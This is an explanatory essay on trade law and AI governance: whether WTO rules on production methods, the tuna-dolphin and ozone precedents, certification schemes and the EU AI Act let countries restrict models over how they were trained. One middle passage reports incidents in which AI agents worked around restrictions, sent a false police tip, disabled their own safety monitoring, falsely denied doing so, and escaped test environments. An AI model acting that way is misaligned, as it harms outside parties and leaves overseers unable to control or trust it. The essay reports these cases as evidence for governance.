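# Conditioning market access on how AI models were trained: trade law and practical enforcement

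## What rules on production methods are, and why AI training might need one

A process and production method, or PPM, is the way a producer makes, grows or harvests something. Governments sometimes let goods into their market only if the producer used an acceptable method. For example, they may ask whether a sawmill heat-treated its timber, or how a fishing crew set its nets. Since the early 1990s, trade lawyers have argued over how far the rules that now belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) permit this. The argument now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a country that distrusts how some foreign developers train their models might want to exclude those models, even if they look and perform exactly like models trained with every precaution.

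### Methods that leave a trace and methods that do not

The usual vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) classifies a method as product-related if it affects the characteristics of the finished product, and as non-product-related otherwise. Spraying crops with pesticide is product-related because residue can remain on the food. To illustrate a non-product-related method, the OECD used a hypothetical import ban on computer chips cleaned with chlorofluorocarbons, which deplete the ozone layer. Such chips work as well as any others, and the damage happens at the factory and in the upper atmosphere.

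Later writers kept this distinction. *Fighting Climate Change* (2021), a post on the trade-law blog Regulating for Globalization, describes non-product-related methods as those that leave no physical trace in the product. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, applies the term to services as well as goods. This broader usage suits AI, since most people use a model over the internet and never possess a copy.

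Governments have found it much easier to defend rules on production methods that leave a trace in the product. For example, a country cannot protect its forests from a pest carried by untreated timber if it exempts foreign sawmills from treatment rules. When a method leaves no trace, the importer's interest is less obvious. The OECD sorted these cases by where the damage falls: on a neighbouring country, on migratory species and other shared living resources, on the whole planet, or only on the producing country. It thought demands for common standards were hard to justify in the last case, because countries differ in wealth, environment and preferences.

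Inspectors cannot always find the trace that a production method leaves in a product. The OECD noted that some product-related methods are hard to verify by looking at the product, or need very sophisticated tests. Such goods may have to travel with a certificate of how they were made, and in practice the exporting country usually does the certifying.

### The duties that such a rule runs into

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and has been part of WTO law since 1995. Four of its provisions matter here.

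Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that a country may not discriminate among foreign suppliers. If it admits tuna from Japan on certain terms, it must admit like tuna from Mexico on the same terms. Products are "like", roughly, when they compete closely enough that the law requires equal treatment for them, and much litigation is about whether particular products meet that test.

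Under the national treatment duty in Article III, laws that affect the sale, distribution or use of goods must treat imports no less favourably than like domestic goods. A law can treat imports differently without treating them less favourably. South Korea, for example, made small butchers choose between selling domestic beef and selling imported beef. In 2000 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, held that this formal separation did not settle whether Korea had breached the duty (reprinted in part in Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017, *International and Regional Trade Law*). It found a breach because the measure had shifted the conditions of competition against imports.

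Article XI bans prohibitions and restrictions on imports other than duties, taxes and charges. On its own, it would prevent countries from stopping unsafe toys at the docks. But under a note to Article III, a domestic law that applies to both an imported product and the like domestic product counts as an internal regulation, even when customs officers enforce it on the import at the border, and is judged under national treatment. The tuna panels first had to decide whether this note can cover a rule on production methods.

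Finally, Article XX sets out general exceptions. A measure that breaches one of the other duties may still stand if it serves a listed aim, such as protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, or conserving exhaustible natural resources. The government relying on an exception must prove that the exception applies. It must also satisfy the article's opening clause, the chapeau, which forbids applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or using it as a disguised restriction on trade.

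A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services and has comparable duties and exceptions. Many of its duties bind a country only in sectors it has chosen to list.

### Tuna and dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, schools of tuna often swim below herds of dolphins. Fishing crews there learned to find the tuna by looking for the dolphins. They encircled both with a purse-seine net, which closes at the bottom, and hauled in the tuna. Many dolphins died in the nets, including an estimated 133,000 in 1986.

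The United States had limited such killing by its own fleet under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972. By 1990, a permit allowed its tuna boats in the region to kill or injure no more than 20,500 dolphins a year. The Act also required the government to ban tuna from any country whose fishing harmed marine mammals beyond US standards. To escape the ban, a country fishing in the region had to prove that its regulations were comparable to US regulations and that its fleet's average kill rate was no more than 1.25 times the US fleet's rate over the same period. Mexico came under the ban in early 1991. A secondary embargo covered tuna from "intermediary" countries, including France, Italy and Japan, unless they proved that they had also banned the tuna that the United States banned.

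Mexico complained, and in *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991) a GATT panel ruled in its favour. The United States had argued that it was only enforcing its domestic fishing rules at the border, as the note to Article III allows. The panel replied that the note covers only measures applied to "the product as such", and that rules about dolphins did not regulate the sale of tuna and could not change tuna as a product. It noted that governments had agreed that a country may adjust at the border for taxes levied on products but not for payroll taxes or social security charges, and thought it would be odd to be stricter about taxes than about regulations. National treatment therefore meant comparing Mexican tuna with American tuna, regardless of how many dolphins died in catching it. Because the note did not apply, the embargo was an import prohibition under Article XI, and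 the United States did not argue otherwise.

The 1991 GATT panel also held that the exceptions for animal life and health and for natural resources did not apply beyond the importing country's jurisdiction. The text of the life and health exception did not settle the point, so the panel looked at the drafting history, where the negotiators' concern had been sanitary rules inside the importing country. It also considered the consequences, reasoning that if every government could use market access to prescribe life and health policies for the others, only countries with identical regulations would have security under the treaty.

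The panel added that the embargo would have failed anyway. The United States had not shown that it had exhausted the alternatives, especially a negotiated agreement. It had also tied Mexico's permitted kill rate to the American fleet's actual rate over the same period, so Mexican officials could not know at any given moment whether they were complying. The United States could have fixed that last defect by setting the rate in advance, but it could not have solved the territorial problem by redrafting the rule.

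One part of the American scheme survived, a separate law that reserved the "Dolphin Safe" label for tuna that met certain conditions. The panel rejected Mexico's claim that this law discriminated among foreign suppliers. Tuna could be sold with or without the label, and any advantage from the label came from shoppers' free choice. The conditions applied to every country's boats in those waters.

The European Economic Community and the Netherlands brought the second case, mainly because of the secondary embargo. The panel in GATT's *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1994) agreed with the first panel that how a crew catches tuna does not affect the tuna's inherent character, so the note did not apply and the embargoes breached Article XI. Unlike the first panel, it found no territorial limit in the text of the exceptions. It reasoned that the treaty's exception for products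 of prison labour concerns events abroad, and that international law lets states regulate the conduct of their own nationals and ships outside their territory. It therefore accepted protecting dolphins in the Pacific as a permissible aim.

The problem was how the embargo worked. It shut out all the covered tuna from Mexico and similar countries because of their policies, whether or not the crew that caught a particular fish had harmed any dolphins. Turning that tuna away could help dolphins only if other governments changed their laws in response. The 1994 GATT panel held that a measure which works only by forcing such a change is neither "necessary" to protect animal life nor "primarily aimed at" conservation.

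In practice, this may leave an importing country with little more room than the 1991 ruling did, because a ban on goods made by a harmful method nearly always works by persuading somebody abroad to stop using it. But the 1994 reasoning is directed at pressure on governments. It is somewhat unclear whether it also applies to a rule that judges each producer on its own conduct and admits careful producers wherever they are based. A rule for AI developers would more naturally take that form.

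Neither ruling became binding. Under the old GATT system, a report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing party could veto it. In July 1994, Mexico, Japan, Australia, India and others spoke in the GATT Council for adopting the second report (Raghavan, 1994, *Council Members for Adoption of Tuna Panel Ruling*), but the United States blocked it.

The rulings still shaped opinion. *Tuna – Dolphin Forever* (Sifonios and Ziegler, 2020), a history of the dispute, describes how commentators in the following years often assumed that PPM measures were unlawful, with some calling this settled case law. The view was attractive partly because a line between products and processes is easy to apply. It also reflected fears about what PPM measures might allow. Venezuela had asked the first panel whether a country might next refuse farm goods from places that lacked food programmes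 for their poor. Developing countries in particular saw a way for rich importers to impose their own priorities on everyone else, and trade officials worried that protectionists would use conservation as a pretext.

Critics found the legal reasoning weak. In *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, Howse (2002) accuses the first panel of ignoring the treaty's text and following an intuition about "green" protectionism. He adds that before 1991 most people had read Article XX as favouring the environment when it conflicted with trade. In *The Law of Environmental 'PPMs' in the WTO*, Charnovitz (2002) reviews the case law and concludes that WTO rules do not prohibit PPM measures. Sifonios and Ziegler think the warning about identical regulations is considerably overstated, because WTO members have challenged so few such measures.

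The critics have largely won the legal argument. The Appellate Body abandoned the tuna panels' approach in 1998, in a dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, and in December 2018 it upheld a much-revised version of the American dolphin-safe label. Opinion among trade officials changed more slowly. Potts found in *The Legality of PPMs under the GATT* (2007) that academics were increasingly willing to accept PPM measures, while trade officials still tended to think them contrary to WTO law. An official who proposes a PPM measure for AI is likely to meet that view.

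### Sorting AI safety practices

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. If a training method leaves a trace in the model, as a pesticide can leave residue on food, the trace is a difference in those numbers, and so in how the model behaves.

Some safety practices make such a difference. A developer may filter the training data, for instance by removing technical material on dangerous pathogens, and the resulting model should contain less information about them. Safety training, in which the developer trains the model further so that it refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly, alters the model's weights. Both are product-related methods. An importer could in principle look for their effects in the finished model, but the OECD's caution about inspection applies here. If the model refuses a request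 in a test, the importer cannot tell from that how the developer produced the refusal, or how well it will withstand attempts to get around it.

Other practices do not change the model's weights. A developer that guards its model against theft may sell the same product as one that keeps it on a poorly protected server, and the customer's version stays the same even if a thief copies the file. Monitoring internal use also leaves the weights unchanged. This means tracking what the developer's own staff and automated systems do with a model, often before any customer has access.

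Tests run before release also belong here, though they fit less well. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not alter it. If the developer finds a problem and retrains the model, the retraining leaves a trace, but a model that passed every test can be identical to one that nobody tested. In the OECD's scheme, methods without a trace do their harm during production, whereas the harm that a missing test could have prevented may well occur in the importing country, when people use the model. An importer could therefore defend a testing requirement as protection for its own people, a defense that was never available to the United States in the Mexican tuna case.

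If a rule required dangerous-capability tests during training, secure weights and monitoring of internal use, almost none of these practices would leave a trace in the finished model. Events in 2026 suggest that harm can arise apart from the imported product, so an importer that examined only the finished model could miss it.

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, which Fortune covered in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.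 Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases, as described by OpenAI, in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. In December, Reuters noted that both companies had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

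The known damage from these incidents is modest, and one of the models, Haiku 4.5, was already on sale when it wrote to the police. No customers were involved in any of the incidents. The harm came from the developer's own testing and operations, and it reached outsiders. An inspector who examined only the product on sale would have missed the activities that caused it. A more capable model could do more damage in the same way, to people in any country with an internet connection.

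An importing country has no direct authority over a foreign developer's laboratory, but it can restrict access to its own market, as the United States did with tuna. May it legally refuse a model because of how the developer built and handled it? If so, can it find out what happened abroad and enforce the refusal?

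## Choosing the form of the rule

How an importing country writes the rule partly determines whether it can legally refuse a model and whether it can enforce that refusal. The drafter has to decide whose conduct to judge, what to do about suppliers who do not comply, and whether to act without other countries.

### The model, the developer or the country

The narrowest option is to judge each model separately. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something like this in June 2026. Under his proposal, third parties would test powerful models above a set computing threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). The risks would be cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A refusal on these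 grounds should be easier to defend because it responds to a danger that the model itself poses to people in the importing country. But such tests would miss weak security and unmonitored internal use.

Security and monitoring are company practices, so the rule could require approval of the developer and admit any model an approved developer makes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a domestic scheme in which developers could opt in to certification by private bodies, which could withdraw it for non-compliance. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. An importing country could offer market access as the reward instead. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, points out that the leading laboratories already produce some of the paperwork,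 including test results, monitoring logs and incident records. But a foreign laboratory may not want to show these records to another country's officials.

The broadest option is to ask only whether the developer's home government regulates AI well enough. This saves the importer work, because one assessment covers every developer in a country. But it shuts out careful developers in countries with lax rules, and it can admit a careless developer from a country that passes if the regulator there misses the problem. The 1994 tuna panel objected to an embargo that shut out careful producers in this way, and the later shrimp rulings bear on whether a country-based ban can be lawful.

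### Banning, charging, labelling or declining to buy

A ban is the most obvious penalty for failing the test, and the most restrictive. A charge would leave the model on sale at a higher price, as the EU's carbon border charge does for steel and cement. But governments can price carbon emissions by the tonne, and there is no comparable unit for a missing safety test. A charge also lets a rich developer pay instead of complying. That is tolerable when each extra tonne does a little harm, but much less tolerable when the concern is a single serious failure.

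A label is legally safer, since the "Dolphin Safe" label was the part of the American tuna scheme that survived a legal challenge in 1991. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* concedes that certification may change little if buyers do not care enough about it, and replies that regulation and market pressure have to make a label effective. One particular reason to expect indifference from AI customers is that they are not the victims in incidents like those Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

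Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats public procurement, along with insurance, auditing and due diligence, as a way to make safer conduct more profitable. WTO rules leave governments freer when they buy than when they regulate, although some have signed a separate agreement that limits this freedom. A purchasing rule would not affect sales to households and private firms, but it could be a sensible first step because officials would learn what evidence developers can supply before anyone loses access to a model.

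### Acting alone or in a group

A country that acts alone can move quickly and set its own standard, but developers may prefer to give up its market rather than change how they work. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, disputes that "middle powers" (significant countries other than the United States and China) have much leverage over AI development. He accepts, as a legal principle, that their laws only set conditions for entering their own markets, but notes that developers cannot feasibly build a wholly separate product for each market. A developer facing a demand about training must therefore change what it does for everyone or leave, and its choice will depend a lot on the size of the market.

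The developer's own government can also withdraw access, so a country that relies on foreign models is in a weak position to threaten their suppliers. Brookings's *Middle power AI agency* reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

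A group of countries can offer access to a larger market than a single country can, and can spare developers from completing different paperwork for each member. But such a group is hard to assemble. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, judges a grand agreement on AI between the EU and the United States unfeasible for now. It considers a later "club" of like-minded democracies more promising.

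### An example rule and four test cases

Suppose one country, acting alone, bars anyone from offering users there a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer proves that it tested for dangerous capabilities during training, secured the weights and monitored internal use.

The threshold of 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications) is a rough stand-in for capability that exempts small developers. The example rule is a ban because there is no measurable quantity on which to base a charge, and a label would depend on buyers who may not care. The rule applies to each model separately, but compliance depends on the developer's conduct, so a careful company can qualify wherever it is based. The developer carries the burden of proof because the importing country has no inspectors abroad. The rule is largely a non-product-related process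 and production method (PPM) measure.

Its effects depend on how the model reaches the user. Four test cases cover most of the ground:

- A foreign model reached online. A user types a request, and a data centre in another country sends back an answer. Nothing passes through customs, and trade lawyers would probably call this a service.
- A foreign open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download and run them. The developer may have no office or customers in the importing country, and a later ban does not erase the copies that people already hold.
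- An imported car containing a foreign model, which might run the voice assistant or help with the driving. Customs officers can stop the car, but its manufacturer may know little about how a supplier trained the model.
- A domestic developer. No import is involved, but the duty not to favour domestic suppliers turns on how the government treats this company. Officials may be tempted to accept weaker proof from it.

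### The proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed published proposal, would apply the rule to countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. Its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The scheme would not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

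To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the standards in its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, with three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for each model above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the example rule. The developer would tell its regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the model. The company itself would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Large data centres, perhaps those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The standards would therefore cover much the same conduct as the example rule, but the developer's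 home regulator would check compliance.

The main reason for this arrangement is to protect developers' trade secrets. Anyone who examines how a developer trains an advanced model may learn valuable algorithms and data techniques. If international inspectors examined the training, rival governments might obtain those secrets through them, and Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency in this way. A domestic regulator would act as a "firewall" by dealing directly with the developer and passing on only what certification requires. It could also respond to a breach faster than an international body that had to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Countries too small to run such a regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor their developers for them.

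This is a serious objection to the example rule, under which a foreign government asks for the sensitive records directly. But the firewall would also have gaps. For instance, a computing threshold needs revising as algorithms become more efficient, and whoever revises it may need to know how good the newest algorithms are. Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading developers to hold back some of that knowledge.

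The design is modelled on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits states, and ships from a failing state risk being detained or refused entry at foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force assesses national controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. In aviation and shipping, the international body supplies the information and national authorities impose the penalty.

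As evidence that the approach works, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers, and that 76% of countries complied with the money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Both figures are weak evidence. Aircraft improved a great deal over those 75 years for other reasons, and countries can adopt the recommendations without reducing money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to measure. The comparison with planes and ships is also limited because a model can serve foreign users without physically entering their country.

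The more original part of the proposal concerns enforcement. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic version, in which each member chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong one, in which a country must write the restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes another will bear the cost. In the strong version, the restrictions apply by default, and members would have to change their laws to avoid imposing them. Neither version needs a treaty, but the strong one would be harder to launch. Trager and colleagues also warn that if one major market left, others could follow.

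The proposal's treatment of trade law is brief and optimistic. According to an appendix, the restrictions are compatible on their face with WTO agreements, though the exceptions can only "arguably" cover production methods. Yet the import ban is extremely broad. In one formulation, any AI involved in developing a product must come from a certified country. Read literally, this would exclude a chair designed with the help of a model from an uncertified country, even though the chair contains no software.

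### What later work adds and disputes

Some later proposals keep the trade restrictions but use them for a more drastic goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition halt the development of more capable general AI. Pressure on outsiders would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting their work. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes ways for a coalition to press others to join, without assuming that many countries take part at the start. These include export controls and import restrictions on AI services from non-members, with the Chemical Weapons Convention as one precedent. Covering services is useful because a ban on goods alone would miss foreign models used online.

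Other writers doubt that enough governments are ready. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that international governance is inadequate, which is partly why it proposes private certifiers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that five of the nine bodies it classes as dedicated AI regulators have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Of 39 absolute prohibitions in these jurisdictions' rules, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Trager and colleagues would certify only countries that can enforce their standards, so few middle powers would qualify today if the certifier were strict.

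There may also be more than one certifier. China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog develops the idea into a treaty-based body that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. If the United States and its allies set up a rival body, an importing country would have to decide whose certificates to trust.

Trager, Kreps and Harack anticipated part of this problem. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the 2023 report, they suggest starting with a few major players whose trade policies would give others a reason to join, an approach already tried in an environmental treaty.

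### The precedent of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its negotiators feared that producers would move to countries outside the treaty and export from there, so they restricted trade with non-members. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes such restrictions as common in environmental treaties.

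*Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, which included refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, and ban imports of those products from non-members. They had until January 1994 to decide whether it was feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them. For AI, the equivalents would be the model itself, a car with a model inside it, and a chair designed with a model's help.

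At that time manufacturers used CFCs to make many goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), an expert panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some of these goods, but only at high cost. In others, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, they would find nothing. The panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. Members accepted this in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, which declared a ban "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the matter regularly. The clause is still in the treaty but has not been used.

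A ban on goods developed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, but worse, because a design carries no chemical residue. Importers could demand records from every firm in the supply chain, as some timber certification schemes do, but the range of goods would again be huge. These difficulties count against the widest version of the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, but much less against the example rule, which applies only when someone offers users the model itself, alone or inside a product.

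The clause may still have had an effect. South Korea increased its own CFC production from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990 and could probably have become self-sufficient, so losing access to imported chemicals was not much of a threat. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty endangered its access to the American and European markets. It joined in February 1992, according to the International Trade Centre's list of members, when a ban on goods made with CFCs was still possible. If the prospect of a ban influenced its decision, the threat worked, although members later found that they could not carry it out.

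India and China responded to financial help rather than to the trade provisions. Those provisions had been public since 1987, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990, and India and China made clear that they would want adequate financial help. Members then agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for when India and China joined, and membership rose rapidly afterwards. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply.

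The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade restrictions from those of the money and other inducements. Brack, in a 1996 study of the trade provisions, is more confident that they contributed significantly to attracting members. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, find that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's later amendments. This is a correlation, and it concerns opening trade more than threatening to close it. The OECD offers the most likely explanation, which is that the fund brought in the largest developing countries and each new member then shrank the market left to those outside, until staying out made little sense for almost any country.

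The treaty also let members keep trading with a non-member if they found that it complied fully with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. An AI agreement could copy this by admitting models from an uncertified country that met the standards in practice. The precedent has limited legal value because no dispute over the trade bans had reached the WTO by 1997, and the 24 countries still outside the treaty had only about 120 million people in total and no significant producers.

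An AI coalition might have a harder start than the Montreal Protocol did. The 46 countries that first ratified the protocol included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. They could threaten to stop both buying from outsiders and selling to them. A coalition of middle powers would begin without the United States and China, where most advanced AI is developed, and would be threatening the countries it relied on for AI.

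## How EU law already reaches training done abroad

The European Union has acted without a coalition. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and some of those duties cover what a company did during training, wherever the training took place. The Act is the closest existing law to the example rule.

### How offering a model triggers the duties

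A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. Since nobody can list all those tasks, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model normally qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large model that only transcribes speech does not qualify. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

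The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and placed it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

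The Commission's examples cover most of the four test cases. A foreign model is on the EU market once people there can use it online through a chatbot or a programming interface. An open-weight model is also on the market once its developer uploads it to a public repository, even one run by another company.

Suppose a carmaker obtains a model outside the EU, builds it into a voice assistant, and imports the car into the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the assistant is placed there, and normally holds the original developer responsible as the provider. If that developer has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, the carmaker becomes the provider instead. This rule prevents models from entering the EU without a responsible provider, but the carmaker may then owe the Commission documents about a training run it had no part in.

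Article 53 sets the duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists them:

- keep technical documentation, including details of the training process, data, computing power and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
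- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The summary is partly for copyright holders. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* describes it as a way to help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary.

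Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, among others. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example rule. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties.

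A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, but it must provide the evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because safeguards are how a provider meets the duties that Article 55 attaches to this class.

### Which duties concern conduct during development

Some of the Article 53 duties only require a developer to describe its training, so a developer could comply by accurately documenting a careless process. The copyright policy also governs how the developer gathers its data.

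Article 55 regulates training most directly. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. The Act's preamble also calls for adequate security, where appropriate, throughout the same period. A developer that left a model's weights on a poorly protected server during training could therefore fall short of this standard even if nobody stole them.

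The Commission may also hear about a model long before its release, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run begins. Early notice lets officials who have to judge conduct abroad question the developer while it can still change its plans, and makes it harder for the developer to reconstruct convincing records afterwards.

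The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, quotes the relevant parts of the code's safety chapter. Companies that sign the code agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before they place it on the market, and to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also tell the Commission how they have used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A company that signs has therefore made commitments to a European regulator about decisions in its own laboratory, perhaps months before any European customer can use the model.

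EU law already contains most of the example rule. It requires evaluation and security, and expects both to start during training. It is less demanding about monitoring internal use, since the passages Pistillo quotes require the company to describe that use but do not clearly require the company to monitor it. The larger difference is that the AI Act lets a developer release a model without the Commission's approval and answer questions later, whereas the example rule requires proof before release.

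Providers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Those that decline are still subject to the Act and have to persuade the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### Recital 106 and copying done abroad

Training a large model involves copying enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. EU law allows such copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections of material) if the developer has lawful access to the works. Copyright owners can opt out, and a commercial developer then needs their permission. But a developer could do its copying in a country that has no opt-out.

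Article 53 does not specify whether the copyright policy must cover copying outside the EU, but Recital 106 in the Act's preamble does. It applies the duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by using lower copyright standards elsewhere.

On this reading, the duty regulates a production method that leaves almost no trace in the product. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage from its training data, but cannot tell from the passage whether its owner had opted out.

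Several scholars defend this reading, and Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, reviews their arguments in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. Abbamonte calls the duty a "market entry requirement". A company that trains abroad must meet the EU's copyright standard only if it wants to sell in the EU. Rosati argues that copying is so essential to a model later offered in the EU that EU law may treat the whole process as connected to EU territory.

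Quintais rejects both arguments. One of his objections is that recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law's purpose, cannot create rights or duties by themselves, as the Court of Justice has repeatedly held. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in his view recital 106 would extend that duty to places the article does not mention.

His other objection is that copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where copying happens governs it. If a developer copies the works and trains the model entirely outside the EU, the EU's opt-out does not apply, so ignoring it breaks no EU copyright rule. Selling the finished model in the EU later does not break one either, because the sale involves no further data mining. Such a developer could truthfully tell the Commission that it had complied fully with EU copyright law, and Quintais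 finds it odd to punish the company for failing to comply.

He does accept that EU law applies when the copying has a clear link to EU territory, for example through scraping European websites. Peukert would similarly make the duty depend on whether the provider scraped sites hosted on servers in the EU. The Act also leaves a practical gap, because its duties do not bind organisations such as Common Crawl and LAION, which collect data that others use for training but are not themselves model providers.

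In June 2025 Quintais developed the argument in a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google. Both companies have an interest in the answer, though he had already published the main objections.

The objection about recitals seems stronger than the one about territory. Quintais concedes that if the duty were binding, breaking it would violate the AI Act without infringing copyright. Conditions on market access usually work this way. The United States, for example, refused Mexican tuna whether or not the crews had broken Mexican law. Territoriality limits where a copyright owner can sue over copying, but it does not by itself prevent lawmakers from refusing a product because of how it was made.

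But lawmakers have to enact that refusal, and the AI Act is weakly drafted on this point. The binding article defines the required conduct by reference to EU copyright law, which mostly applies only within the EU, and only a recital in the non-binding preamble extends the requirement to training done abroad. Courts could still read the article in light of the recital, because the Act applies to foreign providers generally. Until the Court of Justice rules, a developer that trained abroad cannot be sure what its copyright policy has to cover.

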